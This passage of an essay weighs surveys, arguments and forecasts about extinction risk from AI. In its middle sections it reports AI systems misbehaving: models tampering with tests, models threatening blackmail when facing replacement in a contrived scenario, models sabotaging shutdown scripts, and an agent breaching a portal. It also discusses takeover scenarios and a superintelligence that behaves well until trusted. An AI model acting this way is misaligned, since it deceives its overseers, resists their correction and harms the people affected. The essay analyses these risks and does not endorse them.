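The answers in the first row differ by a factor of nine, although they all use the same expert estimates. The ordinary average suits a listener who thinks one of the three experts has the right account of AI but has no idea which. The geometric method assumes that a very low probability reflects very strong evidence, so the step from 0.01% to 1% matters as much as the step from 1% to 50%. Many forecasters like it for everyday questions, but here it makes the result depend heavily on whether LeCun meant 0.01% or 1%, and he has shown no sign of having worked out either. Under this method, a single estimate of exactly zero would also make the combined estimate zero.

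The ordinary average seems the better choice for the founders, whose dispute is mainly about which account of AI is correct. Its own weakness is that anyone can push it up by naming a big enough number. A listener can guard against this by giving less weight to people with less claim to know, but there is no formula for how much less.

### Asking thousands of researchers

Three founders are a very small sample. Katja Grace has led four surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and she answers their critics in an *FAQ* from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey. The researchers tried to contact everyone who had published the previous year at six leading conferences and journals. They offered most people $50 and described the subject only as the future of AI progress.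 They reached 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people, or 15%, responded.

Each person answered one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly everyone also answered a broader question about how machines that outperform people at every task would affect humanity in the long run.

| Question | Median | Mean |
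|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, caused by people's inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same as the first, but within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, if such machines exist | 5% | 9% |

Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers surveyed by email gave at least a 10% chance that their field would end in disaster.

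The medians don't fit together very well, however. Losing control of AI is only one way for AI advances to cause extinction or disempowerment, so the second probability in the table can't be higher than the first, yet its median is twice as high. Grace and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so the wording probably explains the difference. A limit of 100 years made no difference to the median. The medians for extinction or disempowerment also stayed at 5% and 10% between 2022 and 2023, even though AI progressed and the researchers' forecast for machines that beat people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

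Few respondents probably calculated their 5%. It seems to be a way of saying "probably not, but I wouldn't rule it out".

The 2024 survey, with 1,580 respondents, came out only in September 2026, and AI had changed a great deal by then. Opinion about the pace of progress also shifts quickly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster in spring 2026 expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. In the persuasion tournament four years before, superforecasters had expected slower progress than experts.

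### The complaints about the surveys

Thomas Dietterich, a veteran machine-learning researcher, says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions are written from the point of view of an "AI-doomer". He objects in particular that some require respondents to assume machines will one day outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher accepts. That is a fair objection to the last question in the table, but the other three don't require this assumption, and two of them produced the same median. Another critic, Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it.

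O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They think it treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. Grace concedes that the forecasts are unreliable, but replies that governments rely on guesses about AI whether they admit it or not. She adds that people used to say nobody in the field was worried, a claim the surveys put an end to.

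The low response rate is a more serious problem. If all the researchers who ignored the email thought the risk was zero, the true median would be zero. Grace has good evidence against the most common version of this worry, that the people who responded were mostly those already alarmed about AI. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median was also 5%. About 95% of people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit on seeing the word "extinction". Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond but more worried when they did, which would make the survey understate concern.

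None of this deals with sceptics who stayed away because they disapproved. When Grace's team asked people in 2024 why they had declined, only twelve replied, and two of them said that one reason was that they disliked what such research might lead to. AI Impacts says that reasons of opinion could explain something like 10% of refusals, though it doubts the number is so high. Even if it is, those people would make up only 8.5% of the researchers contacted (10% of 85%). If they would all have answered 0%, and everyone else who stayed silent thinks like the people who replied, the true median is at about the 45th percentile of the answers Grace received. That answer was also 5%, the same as the median of those answers. A much bigger boycott could change the result, and nobody can rule one out when 85% of researchers didn't reply.

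People who write "5%" may not mean it. The persuasion tournament's organizers asked college graduates about extinction from AI in two ways. One version gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and let people answer in the form "1 in X". Estimates in that version were nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that nobody else has yet reproduced this result, and that someone whose real guess was one in a million would type 0 or 1, not 5. She also points out that researchers who have thought hard about the subject give slightly higher numbers than the rest. These are decent answers to the claim that people round clumsily, but the experiment may show a worse problem, which is that many people have no settled probability until someone asks for one.

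### What worries researchers most

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London emailed a survey to 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online. They asked respondents to name the one thing about AI that most worried them. Of the 4,260 people in the final sample, 3,718 answered that question. Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6%, ahead of misuse, misinformation and jobs.

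The two teams have argued about whose survey is better. AI Impacts contrasts its own 15% response rate with 4% for University College London, but its own figure counts everyone who answered any question, while the other counts only people whose answers the team kept. If both count the people who finished, the rates are about 14% and 5%. AI Impacts still has a clear advantage, and it also did more to find out whether the people who didn't reply were different.

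The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers into 51 categories. "Alignment and control" accounted for 4% of the answers and "advanced AI" for 2%, with a bit more for unspecified fears about safety and for human disempowerment. Adding all of these to existential risk brings the total up to 12%, slightly more than malicious use. But other categories can be merged too. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, puts the various kinds of misuse and overuse together at nearly 25%.

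Karanam calls the results a "clear corrective" to media hype about extinction. They do correct the impression that AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but they don't show that researchers consider it improbable, because nobody asked them how likely it was. Most drivers, if asked what bothered them about driving, would probably mention traffic or the price of fuel, yet they would still agree that they might die in a crash. Similarly, a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and worry more about fake news, which is already here. In Grace's 2023 survey, 86% of researchers thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

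The surveys agree on more than their organisers' dispute suggests. In University College London's survey, 87% of researchers said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them. In Grace's survey, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. Hinton and LeCun each speak for part of the field, but the typical researcher is hopeful about AI and not completely sure it will turn out well.

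More researchers agree with LeCun on the narrower question of whether scaling up current methods will produce AI as generally capable as a person. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought this was unlikely. They answered before the advances of 2026, and some would presumably answer differently now.

### Whether the sceptics have heard the argument

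People who worry about extinction often say that other researchers would worry too if they knew the case for it. Severin Field tested this idea on 111 AI experts, most of them academics. One of the terms Field asked about was "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Bengio's argument about self-preservation and control. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The summary of *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* says that only 21% had heard of it, which the paper's own figures contradict.)

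The experts who knew least about AI safety concepts tended to be the least concerned. One such concept is "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors. Among experts familiar with it, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

Field leans towards the view that scepticism is mostly ignorance, but the study does not establish this. People who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so the worry may come before the knowledge. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was also weak, at 0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Field also gave the experts a short passage to read, in some cases about the dangers of superintelligence, and their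 opinions barely moved. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but it should have changed opinions more if ignorance were the main obstacle. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that paid for the study.

At the other extreme, a February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders found a median p(doom) of 25%, five times the usual median in Grace's surveys. These leaders know the arguments better than almost anyone, which is a reason to take them seriously. But hardly anyone devotes a career to preventing a disaster they think won't happen, so a survey of these leaders will find many who are worried, just as a survey of theologians would find many who believe in God. That is a reason not to treat the 25% median as the view of informed people in general.

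### How far a median goes

The estimates so far range from 5% to 25% depending on which experts are counted, and other surveys define experts differently. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,013 Americans it counted as experts because they had written papers for or spoken at any of 21 AI conferences. It warns that its results represent only the people surveyed, since no one has a list of all AI experts to compare them with.

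Surveys also differ in the outcome they measure. In June 2026 the University of Queensland (2026) announced that experts had given five of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, even if people adopted practical safeguards over the next five years. "Catastrophe" includes financial and social harm, such as an authoritarian takeover, so we can learn little about extinction from these estimates. MIT Sloan describes the study as a Delphi survey of 272 experts, a method in which participants normally see a summary of one another's answers and then revise their own. This can weed out silly mistakes, but it makes the answers less independent by design, so agreement at the end is weaker evidence than the same agreement would have been at the start.

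Grace's surveys have a milder version of the same problem, because they combine extinction and permanent disempowerment in one question. AI Impacts admits that, judging by people's written comments, literal extinction may account for only a small part of the 5%. A newspaper that reports "researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction" therefore claims too much. Reports in several newspapers aren't independent evidence either, since they mostly cite one organisation. AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked for other recent surveys with a similar result, and could name only one earlier survey by a different team, from 2022.

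The most recent survey asked about policy. Sandle (2026) reported on 7 November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of Grace's respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster. Researchers may well have become more cautious since then, as Hinton and Bengio did, but the two surveys asked different people different questions. Someone can also want slower development to protect jobs or security without expecting human extinction.

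Two experts who give the same probability for the same outcome may still disagree about why it is likely. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that one person may have a high p(doom) because he thinks the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because she thinks it can but won't. They would want completely different policies, but a median of their estimates wouldn't show that.

A median of 5% shows that serious concern about AI is a normal opinion among the people who work on it. Hinton and Bengio are more worried than most of their colleagues, but they aren't cranks. LeCun's near-zero estimate is also well away from the middle. The median doesn't show who is right, and it isn't necessarily the number a listener should adopt, even if she trusts the survey completely. If she thinks one of the respondents is right about AI but can't tell which, she should use the mean. On the first question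 the mean was about 16%, three times the median, because a minority of researchers gave very high answers.

A reader can work out how confident she would need to be to side with one founder. Suppose she thinks the risk is 0.01% if LeCun is right about AI and 15% if Hinton is. If she is 80% confident in LeCun, her estimate is about 3%. She would have to be more than 93% confident in LeCun to get it below 1%, or in Hinton to get it above 14%. Prizes, motives, track records and surveys don't justify that much confidence in either man, and if anything does, it is the quality of his arguments.

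## Judging the argument behind the warning

A listener who can't decide whether to trust Hinton or LeCun can still examine their arguments. She will need experts to answer narrow questions, because parts of the argument depend on how training works or how armies fight, but she can judge the argument as a whole herself.

Timothy Gowers, a British mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1998, has tried to judge the argument in public. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) admits that he had avoided the subject because he was afraid of where it would lead. He wondered whether he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without trying to reduce the risk if he came to believe that there was a 30% chance of everyone dying within five years. He stopped avoiding the subject when Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal this summer and immediately gave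 up mathematical research for AI safety, asked him to advise a new institute. Gowers accepted because he didn't know how worried he ought to be.

He thinks arguments about big issues come in layers. The bottom layer is the objections that occur to anyone on first hearing, the next is the standard replies, and above those are the replies to the replies. He says nearly all his own objections to the extinction argument came from the bottom layer. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky that was never released, and he suspects this was partly because he had offered little beyond those objections. His main point then was that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill us, and it wasn't clear that AI wanted anything.

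The usual reply to the complaint about human language is that "want" can describe behaviour. A chess program protects its queen, and its opponents do well to assume that it wants to win, whether or not it feels anything. Cheung defends this reading in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means* and classes the complaint as a bottom-layer objection. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists others, such as that AI is just software, that it has no body, and that extinction is science fiction. There are replies to these too. Software can already send emails and move money, so it could pay people to do physical work for it, though they might notice something odd and tell somebody.

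Gowers asks only that people have an answer to the rejoinders, not that they accept them. The same rule should apply to people who are convinced by the first story of doom they hear. He says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular view of the risk. But he points out that if mathematicians could cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected saving would be more than eight million lives. The arithmetic is right, though nobody knows whether mathematicians can reduce the risk by that much.

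### The argument in steps

Hinton and Bengio have each made the case in several ways. Put as a series of claims, it runs roughly like this:

1. Companies will build AI that is far more capable than people at nearly every mental task.
2. It may end up with goals that its makers did not intend.
3. Gaining power and avoiding shutdown help with most goals, so it will tend to do both.
4. It will be able to defeat human resistance.
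5. People will not stop it, or stop building it, in time.
6. It will then kill everyone, deliberately or as a side effect.

The first five steps are enough for permanent disempowerment, but extinction also requires the sixth. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) presents an older version of the argument, which begins with a "seed AI" that repeatedly improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. The founders' argument doesn't require this self-improvement. If AI became superhuman through twenty years of ordinary engineering, the other steps could still follow, although people would have longer to react.

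### More capable than people

Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander argued about the first step this autumn. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he considers debates a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He also stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the one in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips.

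Pinker's first objection was that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to dull people to clever people to machines and ends in omniscience. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) answered that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that later models will eventually be more intelligent than people. In 2022 he and Pinker had argued about GPT-3's failure to work out how many trophies were on a table after somebody added one. Pinker guessed that larger models would keep failing in such ways, but GPT-4 answered the trophy question correctly. Alexander also says that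 AI's abilities tend to improve together, so the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in either. He expects progress to level off eventually but sees no reason for that to happen just short of human ability.

Alexander has the stronger argument. Since AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September, the first step has looked much less speculative than it did when Hinton left Google. But half of Pinker's objection still holds. A model can do mathematics without a laboratory, whereas somebody has to run an experiment to learn whether a new virus spreads, or wait to see how a general responds to a threat. This part of the objection bears more on whether an AI could defeat people than on whether it could outthink them, and better test scores don't refute it.

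Pinker replied in November at much greater length. Robbins (2026) judges the debate in Ayn Rand's voice in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. According to Robbins, Alexander and Pinker both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it, and they mainly disagree about what kind of thing AI is.

### Goals that nobody chose

Developers train a language model by rewarding the behaviour they like, not by writing goals into it, and the network acquires whatever tendencies earned the reward. A model rewarded when its code passes tests may learn to write good code, or it may learn to tamper with the tests, as developers have caught models doing.

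In his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio answers several groups of doubters. He argues that a sufficiently capable system could take over the mechanism that issues its rewards, and would then have a reason to make sure that people could never regain control of it. Some doubters expect a superintelligence to be kind, and he replies that nobody knows how to make one behave morally.

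Evidence of AI models misbehaving has grown a lot since he wrote that. In 2025, Anthropic let models from several companies handle the email of a fictional firm. When a model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair, it often threatened to expose him. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the result shows what models can do under pressure rather than what they usually do. This year's incidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in, involved real companies.

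Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, draws a different lesson from another incident, in which an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal. He considers the danger mundane and thinks the AI companies are making it worse by fixating on a coming "machine god". He may be right about the remedy, since better security would have helped. But the agent still did something its makers didn't intend, and the second step of the argument requires only that.

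A better objection is that most of this misbehaviour served the task the agent was working on. An agent that cheats to finish a job has no further reason to cheat once the job is done. The extinction argument depends on a system having lasting goals, and there is less evidence for such goals. Today's models also do roughly what people ask nearly all the time. Believers reply that a safe system would behave well while people can check and correct it, but so would an unsafe one that knows it is being watched. That is true, but it means good behaviour can never reassure them much.

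### Power as a means

LeCun's best-known objection is to the third step. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans evolved the urge to dominate because their ancestors competed for rank within groups, and that intelligence does not produce it. They concluded that AI, which has no such evolutionary history, will not have the urge unless somebody builds it in.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered LeCun that year with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if somebody switches it off, so a clever enough robot has a reason to prevent that, even without a survival instinct. LeCun replied that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine such a bare goal, and that engineers could add safeguards whenever they noticed bad behaviour. But safeguards work only if training reliably instils them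 and the machine keeps letting engineers change it. This brought the dispute back to the second step and left it unresolved.

Experiments have helped a little. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some OpenAI models sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down partway through a set of maths problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority, and the resistance disappeared when the researchers told them plainly that it was the shutdown. Palisade then tried clearer instructions on more models and found that several still resisted. A model that ignores a clear instruction to let itself be shut down is worrying, whatever the reason, but these models were finishing maths problems, not planning a takeover.

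The third step is strong for a system that pursues one goal over a long period but weak for one that does a small job and stops. It becomes more plausible each year because AI companies are choosing to sell agents that work on their own for longer and longer.

### Winning, and nobody stopping it

Gary Marcus challenges the fourth step when he demands that somebody explain how machines would win a war. One common reply is that a novice playing the world chess champion can't predict which moves will beat him but can be sure he will lose. This analogy is weaker than it sounds, because chess players begin with equal forces and see the whole board, while an AI would begin with no army, no factories and a very incomplete picture of its opponents.

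It might not have to begin there, though. People are already connecting AI to computer networks, weapons and businesses, and an AI wouldn't have to capture what they hand over voluntarily. Dario Amodei wrote in September that AI might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). Controlling the internet wouldn't amount to controlling the world, but it would be a substantial step towards it.

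LeCun has long argued that defenders will have AI too, and more of it. Bengio replies in his essay that an attacker may still have the advantage, because it can prepare in secret and needs to find only one weakness, while defenders have to cover them all. A new virus is the kind of attack he has in mind. Pinker's point about experiments applies here, since an AI couldn't be sure a virus would work until it had tested it on somebody.

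People might also stop building such systems before any of this happens. Believers have plenty of evidence that people won't stop, since the companies compete with each other and the United States competes with China. Even after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused for only two weeks. But people often act once a danger has hurt someone, and AI has been misbehaving in public while it is still fairly easy to stop.

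Those warnings might not continue. In the scenario *AI 2027*, which Alexander helped to write, a superintelligence behaves well until its makers believe they have solved alignment. Sceptics can reply that weaker, clumsier systems would have revealed such deception earlier, as some already have. Believers can answer that developers would then train out the visible misbehaviour and leave the rest. Both replies are plausible, and there may be no way to settle the question before somebody builds such a system.

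### From losing control to dying out

An AI that has taken control would still need a reason to kill everyone. Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with the reason given in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, the AI is covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and people are in the way, so it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities and sends drones after the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

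There are two main objections to this step. The first is that an AI would depend on people to run its power stations and make its chips, so killing them would destroy it too. That would protect people only until robots could do the work, though building enough robots would take years and give somebody more time to notice. The second is that killing the last few million people would be hard and rather pointless, as the sceptical teams in the 2022 persuasion tournament argued about islanders and forest tribes. An AI could leave them alone, as people leave most beetles alone. But people have also driven many species extinct unintentionally by taking their land.

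No experiment bears directly on the step from AI takeover to human extinction, and this part of the argument relies most on guesswork. So someone can reasonably think a takeover is fairly likely and extinction is unlikely. Christiano's lecture in Toronto is closer to this position than the news reports suggested.

### Other routes to extinction

A critic who refutes one of the six steps has shown that a rogue AI won't kill everyone by this route, but AI could still cause human extinction in other ways. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort the possibilities by whether anybody meant to kill and, if so, who. Any event in which AI helps to kill all or almost all humans must belong to at least one of the five resulting classes, and they illustrate each class with a story.

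| Who intends to kill | How it happens |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and outnumber people as workers, consumers and voters. Solar panels replace farms, and people starve. |
| States | Countries program drone fleets to retaliate automatically, and small clashes grow into a world war. |
| Institutions | A robotics company fighting governments releases lethal germs and keeps the vaccine for its own staff. |
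| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse the murder of humanity in simulated worlds until the plan works. |
| AI | An AI bribes an employee to steal a more powerful system, and together they win a war and later use people as raw material. |

Only the last story follows the six steps closely. The drones in the second story do exactly what their governments told them to do, so they have no unintended goals. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) says that AI could conceivably lead to extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence, which would make even the first step unnecessary.

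The stories are a reply to people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone, but they give little indication of how likely that is. A detailed story feels more believable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less probable. In the first story, for example, robots take to the streets in 2027, some jurisdictions give them rights like those of humans, and by 2030 they are joining the workforce in unionized fleets. Most of the stories also allow for survivors, so they may not describe extinction. The classification doesn't depend on the stories and remains useful as a checklist.

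Franzen says he is less worried about AI killing humanity than about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill each other. He offers this as a reason not to worry about extinction. Most such abuse would fall far short of extinction, but the worst cases are those in the second, third and fourth rows of the table.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who disagree about AI risk can reach agreement by debating it. In its 2022 tournament, neither side changed the other's views much, and critics suspected that the two sides had barely engaged with each other. So in April and May 2023 it brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried specialists, most of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the charity that paid for the study. They read background material, wrote forecasts, argued online and met in pairs by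 video to summarise each other's views. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) reports that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 (median) | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

Even the small change in estimates had little to do with the discussion. Several of the worried participants said they had lowered their estimates because governments and the public were starting to take AI seriously, so they had changed their minds about the fifth step.

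The disagreement didn't come mainly from misunderstanding, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Nor did it come mainly from different expectations about the next few years. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the two groups closer. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave that a 1% chance and the median worried participant 25%, yet the institute calculated that a question this good would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Both groups also said that their estimates would hardly change if AI solved new mathematical problems by 2030. AI has now done so, and by their own account this year's breakthroughs should leave them almost as far apart as before.

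The gap came mostly from four longer-term expectations:

- how soon AI would far exceed people in every relevant field
- how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether killing everyone would stay difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society would respond

These correspond closely to steps 1, 2, 6 and 5. The two groups agreed on more of the first than one might expect, since both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work. But when the institute asked when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future, the median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

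The two groups also disagreed about whether an AI that killed billions of people would go on to cause an existential catastrophe. The sceptics put the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100 at 1%, about ten times their estimate for an existential catastrophe, so they thought it probably wouldn't. The worried group put the chance at 32%, not much above their estimate for the catastrophe, so they thought it probably would.

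An "existential catastrophe" in this study meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a future in which machines rule and people live comfortably would not have counted. The sceptics' 0.12% therefore does not measure how likely they thought it was that people would lose control. When the institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including mass death and widespread misery, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%.

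The remaining disagreement was about outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after people arrived. One reader of the summary commented that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument that doesn't persuade a group of good forecasters probably isn't good enough. That's a sensible rule of thumb, but the same forecasters had underestimated how fast AI would improve, so they could be wrong about arguments concerning AI too. The study also can't show how common either outlook is, because it had only 22 participants and the institute chose them because they disagreed.

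### Multiplying the steps

Several of the sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong, one after another, for humanity to die out. If each step is uncertain, the chance of all of them happening must be small. The table applies this reasoning to invented numbers.

| Step | Overall | If AI is hard to control | If AI is easy to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI far exceeds people | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
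| 2. Unintended goals | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3. It seeks power | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 4. It can defeat resistance | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 5. Nobody stops it in time | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **Disempowerment (steps 1–5)** | **6%** | **41%** | **0.1%** |
| 6. It kills everyone | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **Extinction (steps 1–6)** | **1.8%** | **21%** | **0.01%** |

Multiplying the "overall" column gives a 6% chance of disempowerment and a 1.8% chance of extinction, but this wrongly treats the steps as independent. If the second step turns out to be true, that is a sign that AI is hard to control, which makes the later steps more likely too. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. Her probability for each step is still the one in the overall column, which is the average of the other two columns. But her chance of disempowerment is now the average of 41% if AI is hard to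 control and 0.1% if it is easy, or about 21%, and her chance of extinction is about 10%.

Nate Silver, who forecasts American elections, made a similar calculation in August 2015. He listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination, which alone doesn't prove that the estimate was bad, because unlikely things happen. But surviving the first three stages is evidence that a candidate has a better chance of surviving the fourth.

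One step can also make another less likely. If AI systems with bad goals misbehave openly, people are more likely to stop them. If the chance that nobody acts in time, once the first four steps have happened, is 0.2 instead of the 0.5 in the overall column, the chance of disempowerment falls from 6% to 2.4%.

The estimate also depends on how someone divides the argument into steps. Ten steps with a 90% chance each give a combined probability of 35%, so a sceptic can get a low number just by listing more steps. The worried participants in the collaboration applied the same method to survival, arguing that it requires many things to go right. If five things must go right, each with a 90% chance, the probability of survival is 59% and that of catastrophe is 41%.

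The six steps also leave out the other routes to extinction, which don't depend on an AI seeking power. If she gave those routes a combined 3%, a figure made up for illustration, her estimate would rise from 1.8% to almost 5%, and most of it would come from them.

Anyone who tries this with her own numbers needs to estimate how likely each step is if all the earlier ones have happened, which is harder than it sounds. For the fifth number, she has to imagine a world that already contains a superhuman AI with the wrong goals and the ability to win, and then guess what governments there would do.

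## Whether a probability of extinction can be estimated

A reader who fills in the six steps with her own numbers will get a percentage, but it isn't obvious what the percentage means. Insurers and weather forecasters can check their estimates against long records, whereas there is no record of human extinctions to check this one against.

### What a 10% chance could mean

When a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain, she means that it rains on about one in ten days like this one. A 10% chance of extinction from AI would mean that about one in ten civilisations in our position would die out. This frequency makes sense as an idea, but nobody can measure it by counting civilisations.

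Most people who give a p(doom) are describing a degree of belief, or how strongly they expect something to happen. Someone who says 10% expects extinction about as strongly as she would expect to draw the one red ball from a bag of ten. Degrees of belief can be assigned to one-off events, such as next year's election, and each person's have to be consistent with each other. But two people can each be consistent and still disagree as much as Hinton and LeCun do.

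One way to find out how strongly someone believes something is to offer them a bet. Someone who thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening should pay up to $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if it happens. A ticket that pays out on extinction is worthless because nobody would be left to collect, so whoever bets against extinction has to pay in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world still existed in 2030. Caplan stands to earn about 5.5% a year, which is not far from the long-run return on shares, so the bet is weaker evidence of either man's beliefs than it seems.

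A percentage can also be a way of admitting that one has no idea. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, divide the path to doom into four events: the arrival of AI that does every valuable task better than people, an AI takeover, AI goals that conflict with human welfare, and, if the goals are good at first, a failure to correct them when they go wrong later. Giving each event a 50% chance, a position they call radically agnostic, produces a total of about 19%:

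0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1875

This is close to Bengio's 20% and to the top of Hinton's public range, though Growiec and Prettner stress that the inputs are only their own illustrations. The result also depends on how someone divides up the question. Assigning 50% to each of the first five of the six steps, out of the same ignorance, gives 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Quite different opinions can also produce the same total. Growiec and Prettner get about 20% again by treating powerful AI as certain and giving both a takeover and bad goals a 30% chance.

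Language models tend to give a similar figure. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models, nearly all of which named loss of control as the most likely cause. The models learned from text in which people often say 10%, so their agreement is probably better evidence of what people write than of how dangerous AI is.

### Why nobody can check the forecasts

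People can check a weather forecaster's calibration by counting how often it rained on the days she gave a 10% chance of rain. Human extinction has never happened, can happen only once, and would leave nobody to check the forecasts.

In March 2026, users of Metaculus, a website that scores predictions, put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI accounting for about three percentage points. Growiec and Prettner repeat a warning that such figures are probably too low, because forecasters can safely predict survival if their scores won't matter once everyone is dead.

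In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suspect the opposite bias. They point out that one common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does best to pick a number near the top of her range. That is true of rare events in general, but it is a weak reason to expect inflated forecasts of extinction, because no forecaster would be alive to be penalized.

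Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good record on ordinary questions can't show that somebody is good at judging tiny risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and a second does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure of finding out who was better, or about a trillion under another scoring rule.

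That calculation assumes that the two people forecast events of every likelihood, so rare events make up only a small part of the test. A test made up only of rare events would work much faster. If the second forecaster gave 1% to each of 1,000 unrelated events and none happened, she would almost certainly be overestimating. If her estimates were right, about ten should have happened, and the chance of none would be roughly 1 in 23,000. But this would show only how well she judges events like those. As Narayanan and Kapoor say, a good record of calling elections would not make anyone believe a forecaster's prediction of an alien landing.

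### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic in only three ways: by pointing to past cases, by reasoning from a reliable model, or by asking the sceptic to trust her judgement. They argue that all three fail for extinction from AI.

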